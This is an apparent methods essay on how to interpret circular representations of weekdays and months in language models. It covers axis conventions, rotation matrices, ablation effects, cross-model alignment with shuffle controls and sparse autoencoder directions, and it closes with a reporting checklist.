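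Researchers can establish the cyclic order without coordinates. Gupta and colleagues used only the distances between the seven daily averages to find the shortest closed route through them, and that route followed calendar order. Seven points allow 360 closed routes, so this is unlikely to happen by chance.

Two planes have two principal angles, which describe how they lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between the directions perpendicular to those two, each within its own plane. If the columns of V₁ and V₂ are orthonormal axes for the planes, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂. Rotating or reflecting the axes by Q₁ and Q₂ changes this matrix to Q₁ᵀV₁ᵀV₂Q₂, which has the same singular values, so the angles stay the same. A line and a plane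 have one principal angle. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured 88 degrees between the main clock-time direction and the weekday plane.

All these quantities still depend on the centre, the inner product and the token whose activation the researcher uses. In Llama on web text, the ring's radius shrinks to about a tenth of its weekday-token value at the tokens that follow.

Claiming to have found "the sine component of the months" requires further evidence for that axis, because its direction depends on how the months are numbered. If January is month 0, the sine of the month's angle peaks in April. Karkada and colleagues give April the coordinate 4 in one illustration, which makes January month 1 and moves the peak to March. The text statistics fit both numberings equally well. The claim that "the first axis means winter" has the same problem, even when a principal component happens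 to point toward winter.

### The matrix for "add k days"

On the ideal ring, adding k days rotates a point by k × 51.4 degrees. The matrix Rₖ applies this rotation to the coefficients, and R₁ has rows (0.623, −0.782) and (0.782, 0.623).

If new axes VQ replace V, the coefficients become Qᵀc and the matrix Rₖ, which turns a point by k days, becomes QᵀRₖQ. When Q is a rotation, QᵀRₖQ = Rₖ, because rotations in a plane can be applied in any order and the turns by Q and Qᵀ cancel. The matrix is therefore the same in every orthonormal basis of the same handedness. For example, after the 30-degree turn of the axes, Monday was at (0.866, −0.500). Multiplying by R₁ gives (0.931, 0.365), Tuesday's position in the same axes.

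A reflection Q turns the rotation matrix Rₖ into its inverse, QᵀRₖQ = R₋ₖ, because reflecting the plane, turning it anticlockwise and reflecting it back gives a clockwise turn. The matrix for "add one day" in one researcher's axes is therefore the matrix for "subtract one day" in another's mirrored axes. Apart from this choice of direction, two researchers can compare their matrices without first aligning their planes.

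If the axes are not orthonormal, the matrix entries change but the sum of the diagonal does not. With Monday and Tuesday as axes, R₁ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 1.247), and its diagonal still sums to 1.247, twice the cosine of 51.4 degrees. In three dimensions, rotations generally don't commute, so the entries depend on the axes even when the axes are orthonormal.

A matrix of this kind exists for every evenly spaced ring, so fitting one to the averages for the seven days of the week is no evidence that the model adds days by applying it. Evidence for that has to come from the weights or from an intervention.

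*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* provides such evidence for a different feature. To predict line breaks in text of fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the line's maximum width. The researchers found an attention head, a component that compares vectors from different tokens, whose weights slide the curve of character counts along itself. This lines up each count with a slightly larger width, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. They also point out that a strongly curved line in several dimensions need not have a linear map that slides it in this way, although curves built from sine and cosine pairs do have one.

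The evidence suggests that Llama does not use rotation to add weekdays and months. Feucht and colleagues, who argue that the model computes an ordinary sum, found that it answered 92 per cent of weekday questions and 82 per cent of month questions correctly when the interval was no longer than one cycle. Most errors came on questions where the answer passes the end of the week or year. A rotation has no end point, so this pattern fits counting better. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, copying the relevant part of its activation into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. We can safely claim that the ring would allow a model to add days by rotation, but not that Llama does so.

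### A weekend axis in a ring without a weekend

Take the axis that points from the centre to the midpoint between Saturday and Sunday. The days of the ideal ring have these coordinates along it:

| Days | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday | 0.90 |
| Friday and Monday | 0.22 |
| Thursday and Tuesday | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −1 |

Any threshold between 0.22 and 0.90 on the weekend axis separates the weekend from the other days without error. But turning the axis in steps of 51.4 degrees gives the same four values for each of the other six pairs of neighbouring days. A straight line can't separate any of the remaining 14 pairs from the other days. The weekend axis therefore follows from the order of the days, so finding it isn't evidence of a weekend feature. The weekend axis is also the Wednesday axis with its sign reversed, so "not Wednesday" would be just as good a label.

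A single direction can predict a quantity very well and still be the wrong description of how a model represents it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe along one direction predicted the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985, although the model represents these counts along a curve in six dimensions.

Displacement from the ideal ring would be better evidence. If the model also represents what Saturday and Sunday have in common, the two days might lie closer together than other neighbouring days, or share a shift out of the plane. The ring in Llama is uneven, but one of its seven gaps has to be the smallest, and if every ordering of the gaps were equally likely, the Saturday–Sunday gap would be the smallest one time in seven. A more specific prediction is that this gap is the smallest and the gaps on either side are the two largest, which would happen by chance one time in 105.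 Researchers would need to choose the prediction before measuring the gaps, then test it with other prompts and models.

The other kind of evidence is a separate causal effect. Suppose a prompt about an office on Saturday leads the model to predict that the office is closed, and we replace only the activation's component in the weekday plane with Wednesday's. If the model then named Wednesday as the day but still predicted a closed office, it would have to be getting the weekend information from outside that plane.

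Testing for a weekend direction inside the plane is harder, because pushing Wednesday's activation far enough along the weekend axis carries it through the centre to the other side, where the model may treat it as Saturday or Sunday. Replacing Wednesday's whole position in the plane with Saturday's or Sunday's shows how much changing the day does alone. The push is evidence of a separate weekend effect only if it does more than the change of day can explain.

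### Ablating one axis folds the ring

Setting one coefficient to zero moves every day onto the line through the centre perpendicular to the ablated axis, so days on opposite sides of that line can land on the same point.

| Line that remains | Days that land together |
|---|---|
| Through Monday | Tuesday and Sunday; Wednesday and Saturday; Thursday and Friday |
| Through Tuesday | Monday and Wednesday; Thursday and Sunday; Friday and Saturday |
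| Through Wednesday | Saturday and Sunday; Friday and Monday; Thursday and Tuesday |
| Perpendicular to the Monday line | None, but Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.19 apart, as are Saturday and Sunday |

The circle of weekdays can be folded onto a line through any of the seven days. Each fold merges three pairs of days, and each of the 21 pairs merges in exactly one fold. An experimenter who keeps the Wednesday line could report that the ablated direction "distinguishes Saturday from Sunday". That is true of this fold, but an experimenter who keeps the Monday line could make the same claim about Tuesday and Sunday.

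The effect on the model can be larger than the table suggests. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral mainly uses the angle to identify the day. When only the Monday line remains, Monday, Tuesday and Sunday all point in Monday's direction, while the other four days point midway between Thursday and Friday. A model that uses only the angle can then distinguish at most two groups of days. An experimenter can avoid choosing an arbitrary direction by ablating the whole plane. To look for a special direction, it is better to ablate many directions covering 180 degrees, one at a time, and report the effect of each.

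### Comparing two models

To find out whether two models arrange the days in the same way, we first have to remove the arbitrary difference between their axes. Let A and B be matrices with seven rows, one for each day's average position in a model's weekday plane. Subtract the mean of the rows from each matrix, then rescale it so that its squared entries add up to 1. Orthogonal alignment, also known as Procrustes alignment, finds the orthogonal Q that makes AQ as close as possible to B:

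1. Compute the 2 × 2 matrix AᵀB.
2. Write its singular value decomposition as UΣWᵀ, where U and W are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal.
3. Set Q = UWᵀ.
4. Add the two singular values in Σ. This sum is the alignment score, and it equals 1 when the two shapes match exactly.

Q may be a reflection, because neither plane has a front or a back.

The fitting raises the score even for unrelated arrangements, so the score needs a control. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the correspondence between the two models' inputs and recompute the similarity score. Here this means shuffling the day labels in one model and fitting a new Q each time. If b of K shuffles score at least as high as the true labels, the p-value is

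p = (1 + b)/(K + 1)

For two ideal weekday rings, shuffled labels score roughly a half on average. A shuffle that only swaps two neighbouring days scores 0.89. Fourteen of the 5,040 possible labellings give a perfect score, because they only rotate or reflect the ring. The p-value therefore can't fall much below 14/5,040, or about 0.003, however many shuffles we run. A perfect score shows that both models have evenly spaced days in the same cyclic order, but because rotated labels also score perfectly, it does not show that Monday has a special position in either.

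Aligning more dimensions can make the test useless. After whitening in six dimensions, the averages for the seven days are all equally far apart, so every shuffled labelling scores 1.

Searching for the best-matching layers also raises the score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best pair will score higher than a typical pair even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search for every shuffle and recording the highest score each time. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does the same and applies each shuffle to all layers at once, which preserves the relations among a model's layers.

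Alignment can change a comparison between models so much that the comparison needs a control. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an independent researcher applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one small Pythia model to the activations of eight others, which had the same design but different random starting weights. From the second block of layers onward, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After an orthogonal alignment of the activations, it explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer.

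This is good evidence that an unaligned comparison can fail badly, but weaker evidence that the two models have the same features. Random Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance reached 94 to 98 per cent on the same measure, so a rotation that merely matched the covariances might do about as well as one that matched the features. Shuffling the correspondence between inputs and refitting the rotation would help distinguish the two explanations.

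### Single directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder's direction may be most active on Tuesday without being an axis of the ring.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a curved feature:

- In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the feature's subspace, and the same group reconstructs every point.
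- In shattering, different directions respond to different regions, with almost no overlap.
- In dilution, many overlapping and partly redundant directions share the work, and no small group is enough.

Only capture could provide anything like a set of axes, but it would provide too many directions to form a basis of the plane. The coefficients of a standard sparse autoencoder are never negative, so two directions can reach only the points in the wedge between them, and a ring around the origin needs at least three.

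Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they added directions one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of the remaining variance. On average, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the dimension of the feature's subspace. They conclude that these autoencoders mostly dilute curved features.

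When points sampled from the space around the seven weekdays were coloured by their most active autoencoder direction, individual directions specialised in individual days, but the shape of the regions depended on the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active coefficients divided the space by angle, while those trained with an ℓ1 penalty divided it along straight boundaries. The activations came from the same Llama model, so these boundaries reflect the design of the autoencoder and cannot be read as boundaries in the model.

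Their results also suggest caution about grouping directions by similarity. They took three directions for each of three features (colours, days and temperature) and tried to recover the groups. Similarity, which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday ring, did not separate the groups clearly. Statistics on which directions are active together worked better. The test used only nine directions, so it shows only that similarity can miss a group.

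A feature can be accurately described both as a set of directions and as a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports ten dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each respond to a range of character counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. For most counts, two of the features are active. The average activations for the 150 possible counts also lie along a smooth curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variance. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. An interpreter can therefore read the count from the active features or from the position on the curve. But ten directions in six dimensions are not a basis, so they don't give each point unique coordinates.

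It is less clear whether another autoencoder would find the same directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many sets of directions can describe a curved feature equally well, which could explain why autoencoders with different random starts often find different ones. In Haiku, however, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts in very similar ways, and the researchers call this division "in some sense canonical". They hypothesise that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the ranges develop.

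A uniform circle has no natural starting point, so two autoencoders could place their directions at different angles on it. The seven weekday clusters could fix these angles, since a direction through a cluster reconstructs it well. Training several autoencoders and measuring the angle of each direction from Monday would test this. But even if the angles were stable, they might only reflect where the clusters are.

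### A reporting checklist

A report on a circular feature should cover the following:

- The model, layer, token position and prompts, and how the researcher found the plane.
- The centre, the inner product and the weight given to each value. Uneven weights alone can produce a Monday axis.
- The radii and the gaps between neighbouring values, with their uncertainty and the scatter around each value.
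- Which value has angle zero and which way the angles increase, stated as conventions.
- The residual symmetry group of the distribution, or at least whether the points look like a uniform circle, an even cycle or an uneven one.
- For a named axis, how well the same label would fit after turning the axis by one, two or more steps, and what evidence other than the fit supports the name.
- For an intervention, whether it changed the whole plane or one direction, and what happened with other directions.
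- For a claim that the model uses the ring, the weights or interventions that support it. Seven minima of sensitivity, for example, are evidence for seven positions, not for two axes.
- For a comparison between models, which transformations the alignment allowed, how many pairs of layers the search covered and how shuffled labels scored.
- For directions from a sparse autoencoder, its type and size, how many directions cover the ring, and whether a second training run puts them at the same angles.
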